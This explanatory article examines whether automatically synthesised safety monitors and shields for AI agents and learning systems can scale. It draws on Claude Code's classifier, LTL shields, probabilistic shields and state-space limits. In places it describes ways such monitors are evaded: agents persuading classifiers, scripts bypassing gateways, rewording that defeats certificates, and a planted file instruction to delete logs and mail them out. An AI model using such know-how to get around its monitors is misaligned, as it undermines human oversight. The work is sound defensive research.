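# Whether automatically built safety monitors for AI can scale

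## What a safety monitor is and how one can be built without writing it by hand

A safety monitor, also called a guardrail, is a component that checks what an AI system reads, writes or does, and can flag, block or replace anything that breaks a rule. The rule is called a specification, and it states in plain or formal language what the system must not do. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that must not ship a product before the customer's payment has gone through. A monitor for this specification would be a program that follows the agent's actions and stops any shipping request with no payment before it.

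Programmers used to turn a written safety rule into a monitor by hand. Software can now do much of this work through synthesis, in which an algorithm or a model produces the monitor from a specification or from data. Synthesis is attractive when language models work as agents, calling other software to send email, move money or edit files, because the actions and the rules then multiply faster than anyone can write checks for them. It is less clear whether synthesis can keep up and how much human work it saves.

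Monitors are older than language models, and a small example from computer security shows what writing one by hand involves. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes a monitor for the rule that a program must send no messages after it has read a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It starts in the first, where every action is allowed, and moves to the second when the program reads a file. The second state has no transition for a send, so trying to send a message ends the program. Anyone can check this monitor by eye, but a few hundred monitors for rules that refer to each other would be much harder to check.

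### Where a monitor sits and what it can do

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two monitors in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The first, a probe, scans web pages, files and command output for planted instructions before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if it finds any. The second, a language model, classifies each potentially damaging command before it runs. This classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve a command. When the classifier blocks a command, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and asks a person.

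Other monitors check a finished answer before the user gets it, or read the event log afterwards. OpenAI has monitored its own coding agents after the fact. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade outlet, this monitoring covered tens of millions of agent sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests. A log monitor can use the whole session and doesn't have to be fast, but the damage may already be done by the time it raises an alert.

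A monitor's placement limits what it can achieve, however good its rules are. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, point out that a control can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where it sits. A gateway between the agent and its tools receives each request in full, but a script can bypass it by opening its own network connection. A monitor in the operating-system kernel detects nearly everything, but lacks the content that would show whether a transfer was harmless. Anderson's older criteria for a reference monitor, which *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies to agents' tool calls, require that it run on every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to verify. A language model serving as a monitor is far too large to meet the last criterion.

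A monitor also needs memory to enforce rules about the order of events. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) observes that many agent guardrails evaluate only the current call. These guardrails cannot enforce "no shipping before payment", because a shipping request looks the same whether or not the customer has paid.

Schneider's monitors could respond to a violation only by halting the program. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) added monitors that can drop single actions or insert new ones, and set two requirements that are still central to the subject. Soundness means that everything the monitor lets out obeys the rule. Transparency means that the monitor leaves behaviour that already obeys the rule unchanged. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a monitor that blocks everything is sound.

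Schneider proved that a monitor that can only halt its target enforces only safety properties, which are rules whose violation happens at a definite moment and cannot be repaired later. "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not such a rule, because the confirmation could always still arrive. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that the difficulty remains for agent monitors that can allow, block or substitute an action, because nobody can recall a payment once it has gone out, and blocking it would also stop payments that would have been confirmed.

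There is only poor evidence that handing doubtful cases to a person is safe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they get. The company also paid 1,053 testers to work through coding sessions in which one prompt had been replaced with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. This is a vendor's study of its own product, and the testers may well have been careless because none of their own code was at stake. These limitations don't easily explain the decline over a session, though, which suggests that a monitor has to limit how many cases it sends to people.

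### Three routes that replace the handwork

Hand-written rules are predictable and open to inspection, but *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) says they do not cover the breadth of real policies.

One alternative is to compute the monitor from a formal specification. *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (Havelund and Rosu, 2002) gave an early algorithm for doing this. A person writes a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for rules about the order of events, and the algorithm generates a program that checks whether events follow it. The program's running time grows in proportion to the number of events, and its memory use stays constant. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute a related but more ambitious tool, called a shield, from a temporal-logic formula for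 a system that learns by trial and error. Both methods reduce the person's job from writing a program to writing a formula, but far fewer people can write the formula.

A language model can also write the rules or the code. In *Autoformalization*, one model drafts access rules from policy documents and another criticises the drafts. The final rules are written in Cedar, a language for access policies. The monitor that runs is ordinary software, so any mistakes the model made are in a text that people can, and probably should, review. In *AIR* (2026), GPT-5 wrote rules for several kinds of agent from a description of the agent and three sample rules. The results were good overall, but some rules fitted only the examples and others were too abstract to catch specific problems. In *AutoSpec* (2026), experts write the initial rules, people label recorded actions as safe or unsafe, and an algorithm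 revises the rules wherever they conflict with the labels.

The remaining method is to train a model on examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, or on people's preferences between outputs. *LPG* (2026) attributes the wide use of such classifiers to their speed. They usually learn a fixed list of harms, but newer ones accept a written policy at run time and need no retraining when it changes. A purely trained monitor's specification is spread across its training examples, so there is no written rule to check when it makes a mistake.

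Real systems mix these approaches. The Claude Code classifier is a trained model, but it works from a prompt with more than twenty blocking rules that people still wrote by hand, in English instead of code.

### What "scale" can mean

The claim that a method of building monitors "scales" can mean at least five things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

Scaling may mean handling more rules. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten frontier language models and five specialised guard models on policies supplied as text, and found them far from reliable when one rule depended on another. The difficulty therefore comes from dependencies between rules as well as their number. Scaling may also mean handling larger environments, which matters most for monitors computed from a world model, a simplified formal description of how the environment can respond to actions. Ten yes-or-no facts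 about the world give 1,024 possible situations, and twenty give more than a million. This growth is called the state-space explosion.

Monitoring more traffic mainly takes more money and staff. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) covers the costs of storing logs, running the monitor and having people review its alerts. Computing costs can fall steeply. Anthropic cut the overhead of one set of classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier analysis only on what that check flags. There has been no comparable drop in the cost of having an expert decide whether a flagged loan decision was defensible.

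Scale can also refer to the capability of the monitored system. A monitor that works on a less capable agent may fail on one that finds an unusual path to the same harmful result, even if the number of rules and the volume of traffic stay the same. Finally, scale can refer to the amount of human work, which must grow more slowly than the rest for automation to be worthwhile. A generator that writes a thousand rules in an hour doesn't achieve this if an expert must then spend ten minutes on each rule.

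### Two error rates and the arithmetic of rare harm

A monitor can make two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags or blocks. Most monitors produce a score and compare it with a threshold. A stricter threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, a tradeoff that *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) sets out formally. In the Claude Code classifier, for example, a quick first stage missed 6.6% of real dangerous actions and flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a slower stage that rechecks the flagged actions cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

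Low rates can still make a nearly useless alarm. Suppose that 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and falsely flags 1% of the rest. Over a million actions this gives:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

For each true alarm there are about 100 false ones. In general, if *h* is the share of actions that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are real as *h*(1 − *m*) / [*h*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*f*]. When *h* is tiny, the result depends much more on *f* than on *m*. A monitor that caught every harmful action would still raise about 100 false alarms for each true one, but halving the false alarm rate would reduce that to about 50.

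Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), made this argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins. He calculated that with two intrusions a day among a million log records, even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. He expected security officers to start ignoring the alarm well before false alarms became as common as in the table.

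The harm from false alarms depends on what happens after each one. If a person has to investigate them all, 9,999 are too many to handle. If the action is simply refused, as in Claude Code, the agent only has to try something else. A low number of alerts, such as OpenAI's 1,000, makes review feasible but gives no information about what the monitor missed.

### Guarantees and measurements

Some monitors come with a proof and others with a test result, and both are called "safe". A guarantee is a proof that holds under stated assumptions. Alamdari and colleagues prove that when their monitor reports a violation of a temporal rule, no later behaviour could have corrected it. The proof assumes a perfect labeler, the component that decides from raw text which events occurred, such as whether "payment confirmed" is true. If a language model does the labeling and mistakes a customer's promise to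 pay for a payment, the goods can ship before the customer has paid, even though the theorem is still true.

Ray uses an email and payments assistant to distinguish rules that a monitor can enforce without error from rules that it can't. A monitor can perfectly enforce a daily cap on transfers, or a ban on sending anything after the user has revoked access, because software can check the relevant facts exactly. "Never email personal data to an unapproved recipient" requires a fallible judge to recognise personal data. For such rules, Ray offers a statistical certificate, a bound on the miss rate that holds if the violations in use resemble those in the calibration data. An attacker can break that condition by rewording a message, and in bad cases only a monitor that blocks everything meets the bound.

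A measured error rate needs no theorem and includes the judge's mistakes, but it depends on the test cases used, so a monitor has no single miss rate. The 17% miss rate for Claude Code's classifier comes from only 52 real incidents, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The same classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 machine-generated attempts to leak data. A later version, which the company had hardened, missed 7% of a set of attacks that the safety-testing firm Apollo Research had built to defeat it.

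Judging whether a method of building monitors can scale therefore requires more than a proof or a percentage. It also requires knowing what people must still supply (a formula, a world model, labeled examples or an approved policy); what the method guarantees, and under which assumptions; what grows as the rules, the environment or the traffic grow; and how people can find the monitor's errors, especially misses, which raise no alarm.

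## A shield computed from a formal specification

A shield offers one of the strongest guarantees of any automatically built monitor, but it takes a lot of work from people, who must supply both a formula and a world model. Alshiekh and colleagues explain the method with an example small enough to check by hand, a hot-water tank. A program controls the tank's inlet valve and learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to keep energy use low. The program isn't given the relationship between energy use and water level, so it has to experiment, and some experiments would flood the tank or run it dry. The shield must block those experiments and allow all others.

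### The rule and the world model

The tank holds 100 litres. It must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The LTL formula for these requirements has four parts, all of which must hold. G means "at every step", X means "at the next step", and a step lasts one second.

| Part of the formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G(level > 0) | The tank never runs dry. |
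| G(level < 100) | The tank never overflows. |
| G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed)) | A valve that closes stays closed for two further seconds. |
| G((closed ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)) | A valve that opens stays open for two further seconds. |

The world model describes how water can enter and leave the tank. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and none while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second. The model leaves out the heater, which is irrelevant to the rule. It contains no probabilities and treats any flow within these ranges as possible at any time. The model must include everything the real tank can do, though it may also include behaviour that the real tank never shows.

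The shield needs this model because it has to act before anything goes wrong. Schneider's file monitor could wait until the program tried to send a message, since it could always refuse the message. Here, if the tank is nearly full and the valve has to stay open for two more seconds, it is too late to prevent a flood. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this to a car heading for a cliff that has to brake long before it reaches the edge.

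### Solving the game

The algorithm treats the task as a game between two players. The system chooses the valve position each second, and the environment chooses the flows. The environment wins if the rule is ever broken. The game assumes a hostile environment, even though the people using the hot water don't want to flood the tank, because a strategy that succeeds against the most hostile environment also succeeds against any other.

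The tank's game has 602 states, and all but two combine a water level with the valve's recent history. The valve has six relevant histories (open or closed, for one second, two seconds or longer), so 100 one-litre levels would account for 600 states. One of the remaining states represents every breach of the rule, and the other represents every case in which the tank does something the model excludes.

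Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review by several of the method's developers, describe the standard way to solve such a safety game:

1. Start a set of dangerous states with all the unsafe ones.
2. Add every state in which the environment can force the game into the set, whatever the system does.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round adds nothing.
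4. In each remaining state, allow only the actions that keep the game outside the set, whatever the environment does.

The states that remain outside the set form the winning region. The running time grows in proportion to the size of the game.

For the tank, the set starts with the breaches, such as an empty tank or one at 100 litres. The first round adds the states with 98 or 99 litres and a valve that must stay open, because 2 litres may flow in while nobody draws any water. It also adds the states with 1 litre and a valve that must stay closed. The second round adds the states with 96 or 97 litres if the valve must stay open for two more seconds, and those with 2 litres if it must stay closed for two more seconds. The third round adds no states.

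This small set of dangerous states explains the two thresholds in the finished shield, which won't open the valve above 93 litres or close it below 4. If the valve opens at 93 litres, at most 2 litres enter in each of three seconds, so the level reaches 99 at most, but opening it at 94 could bring the level to 100. If the valve closes at 4 litres, the tank loses at most 3 litres before the valve can open again, which leaves at least 1, but closing it at 3 could empty the tank.

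Opening a closed valve at 94 litres is unsafe, but the state itself isn't dangerous, because the system can leave the valve closed. Which actions are safe also depends on the valve's history. At 95 litres, a valve that has already been open for three seconds may stay open for one more, since the level can't pass 97 and the valve can then close. A valve that is closed at the same level must stay closed. A hand-written check with a single limit on the water level would get one of these two cases wrong.

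Researchers have since extended the method to other kinds of rules while keeping this core. For example, in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) compute shields for rules about how fast a quantity may change by adding past states to the game and then solving it as an ordinary safety game.

### Before or after the agent's choice

Solving the game gives a list of safe actions for each state in the winning region. A pre-shield gives the agent this list before it chooses. A post-shield checks the agent's choice and replaces it only if it is unsafe. If the valve is closed at 95 litres, a pre-shield would offer only "closed", and a post-shield would change "open" to "closed".

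A pre-shield leaves the final decision to the agent, but the learning algorithm must be able to accept a list of forbidden actions. Könighofer and colleagues note that several popular algorithms have versions that can do this. A post-shield works with any agent, including one that has finished training and has no information about the shield.

A post-shield can complicate learning, however, because when it replaces an action, the agent gets the reward for an action it didn't propose. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either penalising the proposed action or crediting it with the replacement's reward. With either remedy, the trained agent may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training. They also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one.

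### Two proofs and their shared condition

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield is correct and that it interferes as little as possible. These properties closely match the soundness and transparency that Ligatti and colleagues required of monitors.

The proof of correctness is short. The game starts in the winning region. From every state there, and for every observation the model permits, at least one action keeps the game inside. The shield can therefore always allow at least one action, and the rule always holds.

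The shield is minimally interfering even though it often blocks actions that would have turned out fine. If the valve opens at 94 litres, somebody will probably draw some water and the tank won't overflow, but the shield can't count on this. For any blocked action, the proof constructs an environment that fits the world model and everything observed so far, but in which the action leads to a breach with non-zero probability, whatever the agent does next. A shield that allowed the action would therefore be unsafe in an environment it can't rule out.

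The shield therefore restricts the agent as little as possible only relative to its model. If people always drew at least half a litre a second, opening the valve at 94 litres would raise the level to at most 98.5 litres. A shield computed from a model without that minimum would still forbid it. A more precise model would give the agent more freedom, but someone has to build it and make sure it is correct.

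More seriously, the shield is guaranteed to be correct only while the environment stays within the model. If the mains pressure rises and 3 litres a second flow in, which the model excludes, a valve that opens at 93 litres can take the level to 102 and flood the tank. The guarantee has this limit because the construction counts the game as won by the system whenever the environment does something the model excludes. Without that rule, the environment could win any game by breaking the model, for example by pouring in 50 litres at once, and no shield would exist.

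The construction also provides no emergency behaviour for this case. Once excluded behaviour moves the game into its collecting state, every action counts as winning, so the shield allows all of them. Könighofer and colleagues advise engineers to define a fallback, such as braking or landing, for an agent that ends up outside the winning region. They also note that a shield can keep an agent out of a state marked "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system recognises the obstacle.

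### Early tests, and a test with the wrong model

The 2017 experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues are now mainly of historical interest. They used small models on a desktop computer, and the time needed to compute a shield rises steeply with the size of the model.

| Test | What the shield had to prevent | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9×9 grid | Hitting a wall, or staying on a bomb for more than two steps | 2 seconds |
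| Robot in a 15×9 grid | Hitting a wall or a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds |
| Simulated car driving round a block | Hitting a wall | 2 seconds |
| Water tank | Breaking the four-part rule | Under 1 second |
| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | Running out of oxygen, or surfacing without divers while oxygen is sufficient | Not reported |

The shielded agents followed their rules. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Shielding also sped up learning in most of the tests, probably because the agents wasted less time on failures, although it made no difference to the score in Seaquest.

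These were favourable conditions. Both grid worlds had exact world models. In Seaquest, the agent received only the screen image, but the shield received the depth, oxygen level and number of divers directly from the simulator. The shield therefore had a perfect labeler, which most real systems lack.

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, returned to Seaquest to test what happens when a shield's model is wrong. Their model assumed that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step. After training, they changed the game so that oxygen ran out twice as fast once it had fallen to a certain level. The ordinary shield had kept the agent within the rules in 100% of training episodes, but its success rate fell to 0% after the change.

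The other example is a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stay off when methane is present, because running it then could cause an explosion. A controller computed from the original model, in which high water and methane never occur together, met both requirements throughout training. After a change made them occur together, no action could satisfy both requirements, and the controller failed every time.

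Georgescu and colleagues add a component that compares events with the model's assumptions. When events violate the assumptions, the system pauses the agent, and a learning algorithm weakens the assumptions until a new shield exists. If this isn't enough, the algorithm also weakens the rule. The repaired shields succeeded in every evaluation episode in both examples.

"Success" there means obeying the repaired rule, which may require less than the original. In the mine, the new rule no longer requires pumping while methane is present, so the system can comply while the water rises. That may well be the right choice, but it is a decision about how to run the mine, not a technical correction. The repairs are readable formulas that an engineer can review, but they come only after the environment has departed from the model, which is too late if the departure itself causes the damage.

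### When zero risk is out of reach

A shield like the one used for the tank treats a one-in-a-billion event the same as a likely one. This becomes unworkable when sensors occasionally fail or wind can push a drone off course, because almost every action then carries some risk. Probabilistic shields use a world model with probabilities and allow an action if its risk is low enough.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present a current tool for computing them, a Python library called TempestPy. For an action *a* in state *s*, and a horizon of *n* steps, it calculates

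risk(*s*, *a*) = Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · P<sub>min</sub>(*s*′, *n* − 1).

The sum runs over all states *s*′ that could come next. P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the action leads to *s*′, and P<sub>min</sub>(*s*′, *n* − 1) is the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state from there in the remaining steps. The formula assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible after this action. Suppose an action has a 90% chance of leading somewhere completely safe and a 10% chance of leading to a state from which even the most careful agent reaches an unsafe state one time in five. Its risk is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

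The user sets a threshold, and the shield allows every action whose risk doesn't exceed it. A threshold of 0.05 would allow the action in this example, and 0.01 would block it. If no action in a state meets the threshold, a pre-shield allows those with the lowest risk. This keeps the agent from getting stuck, but it means that allowed actions can exceed the threshold. For a post-shield, the user chooses what replaces a blocked action, for instance a fixed action such as braking.

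TempestPy computes all the risks once, before training. Pranger and Könighofer demonstrate it in two small grid worlds, averaging five training runs per setting. In the first, an agent must cross slippery tiles next to lava, with a 10% chance of slipping to the side. Agents shielded with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 earned high rewards early and rarely fell into the lava. An agent without a shield eventually reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

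The second world contains an opponent that patrols a fixed route and can catch the agent. The model did not use the route and assumed the worst possible opponent, with a threshold of zero. The shielded agent soon learned to reach its goal and kept avoiding capture, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent effectively.

The tool generated both world models automatically from the definitions of the grid worlds, so the models matched the environments by construction. This is convenient for beginners, but the tests therefore give no information about errors in the model. For any other environment, the user has to write the model in PRISM, a specialised language, along with a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. This function is effectively a labeler, and a mistake in it can undermine the guarantee.

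A shield that allows a little risk can work much better than one that allows none. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone in gusty wind with risk thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. The zero-risk shield made the drone take a long detour around a building. With the other two, it could fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls, and it learned faster and earned more reward than with the zero-risk shield or no shield.

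### Why small risks add up

A limit on the risk of each action doesn't limit the risk of a whole run. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that chooses four times between a safe action and one that fails with probability 0.1. If the threshold is 0.1, the risky action always meets it, because the formula assumes that the agent will act safely afterwards. But the agent can take the risky action all four times, for a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

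Pranger and Könighofer write that their shield "provably enforces the specified safety threshold", but this holds for single actions and not for complete runs, unless the threshold is zero and the agent starts in a state where zero risk is possible. The guarantee is therefore stronger in their patrol world, where the threshold is zero, than in their lava environment.

A better formula can't fully solve the problem. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that, in general, no shield can both keep the total risk within a limit between 0 and 1 and allow every agent that respects the limit. Their counterexample has only five states. The agent is sent left or right with equal probability, and on each side it can choose safety or certain disaster. The limit is 50%. An agent that would choose disaster only on the left or only on the right is within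 the limit, but one that would choose it on both sides fails every time. The shield observes only the side the agent has reached, so it can't distinguish these agents. It must either block an agent that respects the limit or let through one that doesn't.

Heck and colleagues also measured how badly a limit on single actions can fail. In one test, a simulated device had to serve requests before its battery ran out, and the total risk was supposed to stay below 1%. A shield that allowed any action adding no more than a set amount to the lowest achievable risk blocked nothing, and the agent failed with a probability of 48%. This rule differs slightly from TempestPy's fixed threshold, but it shares the weakness of judging each action separately.

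Their own shields start by allowing only the safest actions. They then add choices from the agent's records one by one, as long as the worst behaviour the shield permits stays within the risk limit. In the battery test, such a shield kept the risk at 1% and allowed 79% of the agent's actions, compared with 77% for a zero-risk shield. The guarantee held, but the agent gained very little freedom at this strict limit.

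*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gets around the impossibility result by requiring more information from the agent. The agent has a budget of permitted risk and must declare in advance how it will divide that budget among the possible outcomes of each action. In the five-state example, it would have to commit its whole budget to the left or the right before the random outcome is known. The shield can then keep the total risk within the budget without excluding any safe strategy in the model. However, the method needs an agent that can make such declarations.

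### Estimating the world model from data

Engineers rarely know the probabilities in these models and usually have to estimate them from recorded behaviour. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found that shields built by treating these estimates as exact frequently missed their safety target when the samples were small or moderate. Their alternative calculates a range for each probability and guards against the worst values within the ranges. With 95% confidence in the ranges, these shields met the target in all the test environments. They were cautious when data were scarce, and in some cases the data were insufficient to build a shield.

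*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) applies this idea to language-model agents that work with files. Its world model reduces the agent's whole transcript to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent is in a protected directory and whether it has received confirmation. Baheri and Wei estimated the probabilities from 4,000 recorded sessions of a well-behaved scripted agent, in which nothing harmful happened.

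A shield that treated these estimates as exact gave unseen hazards a probability of zero, so it certified zero risk and blocked nothing. A simulated adversary then caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's shield treats an action the records don't cover as completely uncertain, and blocks it if it could lead to harm. Their shield forbade only 4.2% of the combinations of state and action, and the adversary caused no harm. Its certificate also gives an upper limit on the risk of the whole session, because it covers the worst agent the shield would allow.

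They then placed the same shield in front of small open-weight language models. In some sessions, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete logs and mail them out. Without the shield, between zero and 84.7% of sessions were unsafe, depending on the model. With it, none of 1,050 sessions was unsafe. The shield also raised one model's task success rate from 3.3% to 38.7% of sessions, because after each refusal the model went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

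The certificate holds for any language model behind the shield, however capable, as long as the environment and its interface stay the same. But people chose the facts, listed the possible results of each action and defined what counts as harm. The certificate is valid only if these facts contain everything in the agent's history that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei offer a statistical check that can show when the facts are inadequate, and it raised an alarm when they deliberately removed the fact about confirmation. Passing the check doesn't prove that the facts are complete.

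## How large an environment a computed shield can cover

The game for the hot-water tank had only 602 states. Most real environments have far more, because every new moving part multiplies the number. The larger grid world in which Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields measured 15 cells by 9, so a robot in it has at most 135 positions. One freely moving opponent raises this to 135 × 135 = 18,225 joint positions, and four raise it to 135⁵, or about 45 billion. Storing one byte for each joint position would take 45 gigabytes, or 6 terabytes with a fifth opponent.

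The opponent in the actual experiment added far fewer states, because it only circled the centre of the grid. This is probably one reason the shield took so little time to compute.

### The cost of the environment and the cost of the rule

The time needed to solve a safety game grows only in proportion to the game's size, but that size grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the environment. The rule also enlarges the game. Before solving it, the algorithm turns the rule into an automaton, a machine whose states record everything about past events that matters to the rule. The game then needs a state for each combination of an environment state and an automaton state. In the tank example, the game had six states for each water level. Ten unrelated rules that each need three automaton states would together need 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

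A single long formula can require far more computation. Pnueli and Rosner proved in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (1989) that synthesis from full LTL is doubly exponential in the formula's length, *n*. The worst case grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is 65,536 for *n* = 4 and more than 4 billion for *n* = 5. Short rules like the tank's stay far below this worst case, but a long rulebook might not.

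*Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar, 2006) avoids the double exponential by restricting the formulas to a fragment of LTL called GR(1). These formulas have the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the system satisfies these guarantees". An assumption or guarantee can describe the starting state, limit what may happen in the next step, or require something to recur forever. In a mine, for example, the assumption might be that methane always eventually clears, and the guarantee that the pump will always run again.

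Rules about the next step translate directly into permitted moves in the game, so they need no large automaton. The running time grows at most with the cube of the number of game states. But that number still grows exponentially with the number of variables, and a rule that refers further back, such as "stay closed for three seconds", needs an extra variable as a counter. Georgescu and colleagues used GR(1) for the mine-pump controller described earlier. GR(1) lists assumptions separately, so their repair algorithm had a definite set of assumptions to weaken.

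Tools for full LTL are also improving. *SemML* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that uses machine learning to choose which parts of the game to explore first. This speeds up many practical cases but can't remove the worst case. In 2024 the program won the contest for deciding whether any system can satisfy a given formula at SYNTCOMP, the annual competition for synthesis tools.

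### Leaving out what doesn't affect safety

The most effective way to shrink a model is often to leave things out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) does this for Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player collects dots while chased by ghosts. Each dot is either present or eaten, so each one doubles the number of states, and a full model of the classic maze has about 10⁵⁰ states. In this version of the game, the dots affect the score but not whether a ghost catches the player. Leaving them out reduces the model to about 10¹² states.

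A trillion states were still too many to solve together, so Jansen and colleagues simplified the problem further. They calculated risks only 10 steps ahead, analysed each decision separately, and ignored ghosts too far away to arrive within those steps. They also calculated the risk from each ghost on its own and combined the probabilities afterwards. The largest maze required 269,426 separate checks, on models of roughly a million states.

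| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | 10 minutes | 4% | 84% |
| 17×6 | 2 | 18 minutes | 4% | 40% |
| 17×10 | 3 | 1 hour | 1% | 7% |
| 27×25 | 4 | 5.5 hours | 0% | 0% |

These results cover 300 training games per maze. In the largest maze, the shield raised the average score from −129 to 340, but the player never finished a game. Jansen and colleagues attribute this to the 10-step limit, which is too short to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player.

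Treating the ghosts separately may have made matters worse. If a player stands in a corridor with a ghost approaching from each end, it can escape either ghost by running towards the other. A separate check for each ghost therefore finds a way out, even though the player is trapped.

Because the shield judges each action separately, it also gives no guarantee for a whole game. The Pac-Man shield is therefore best understood as a useful heuristic built from many exact calculations.

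Leaving things out also requires someone to know what is irrelevant. A warehouse robot's battery level, for example, matters for collisions if a robot with a flat battery can stop in a narrow corridor. But people who know the environment well can save a lot of work. In a simulated warehouse, Jansen and colleagues computed the shield only for the crossings nearest the crowded exit. Shielding eight crossings raised the success rate from 16% to 71%, and shielding more made little difference.

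### Calculating risks while the agent is moving

Most states in a large model never occur in practice. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues therefore calculate risks at runtime, and only for situations the agent could soon reach (*Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, 2020). They tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which the agent's snake must not collide with its opponent.

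The agent chooses a direction only at junctions. While its snake moves along a corridor, the program builds a small model of the next few steps, covering every position the opponent could reach by the time the agent gets to the junction. It then calculates the risk of each available turn. If the opponent makes a choice in the meantime, the program can update the result.

Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. With 20 steps, the slowest calculations took about 3 seconds, and with nearly 30 they took minutes. The time grows exponentially with the number of steps. It hardly changed when the snakes grew from 10 segments to 15, even though longer snakes can lie in the maze in many more ways. This method is therefore limited by how far ahead it looks rather than by the size of the environment.

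In Snake, looking 15 steps ahead was enough to keep the shielded agent from ever losing through a collision. It won about 96% of its games after training, compared with 54% for an unshielded agent. But there was only one opponent, and a short horizon would be dangerous where trouble develops slowly. A shield that looks 15 steps ahead will allow a path that becomes a trap after 40 steps. The full game solution for the water tank avoids this problem because it looks ahead without limit.

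The calculation must also finish before the agent's next decision. That may be easy for a factory robot whose tasks take minutes, but it is much harder for a car in traffic.

### Splitting the environment into parts

Limited sensors make the state-space explosion worse. If an agent can't tell exactly where it is, the shield must track every state the agent might be in and allow only actions that are safe in all of them. A grid of 64 cells has about 18 quintillion possible sets of cells, but if it is split into four separate grids of 16 cells, each has only 65,535 non-empty sets.

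Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, use this difference by dividing the environment into parts and computing a smaller shield for each, in parallel if necessary. Each part includes the cells just across its border, so its shield can account for the agent leaving. A graph of the connections between parts helps establish whether the agent can still reach its goal through a neighbouring part. Carr and colleagues report that their agents stayed safe in environments a hundred times larger than other model-based methods could handle.

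An environment can also be divided by something other than location. Carr and colleagues mention tracking a vehicle's fuel separately from the obstacles it must avoid. This saves the most computation when the parts rarely affect one another. If the only way round an obstacle uses the last of the fuel, the obstacle shield may block going straight ahead while the fuel shield blocks the detour. Someone then has to analyse the two together, which brings back part of the explosion in the number of states.

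Computing a shield is harder still for several agents that each act on their own information. Könighofer and colleagues note in their 2025 review that most verification problems are undecidable in such distributed settings, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. Existing shields for groups of agents avoid this by handling restricted versions of the problem.

### Positions, speeds and other continuous quantities

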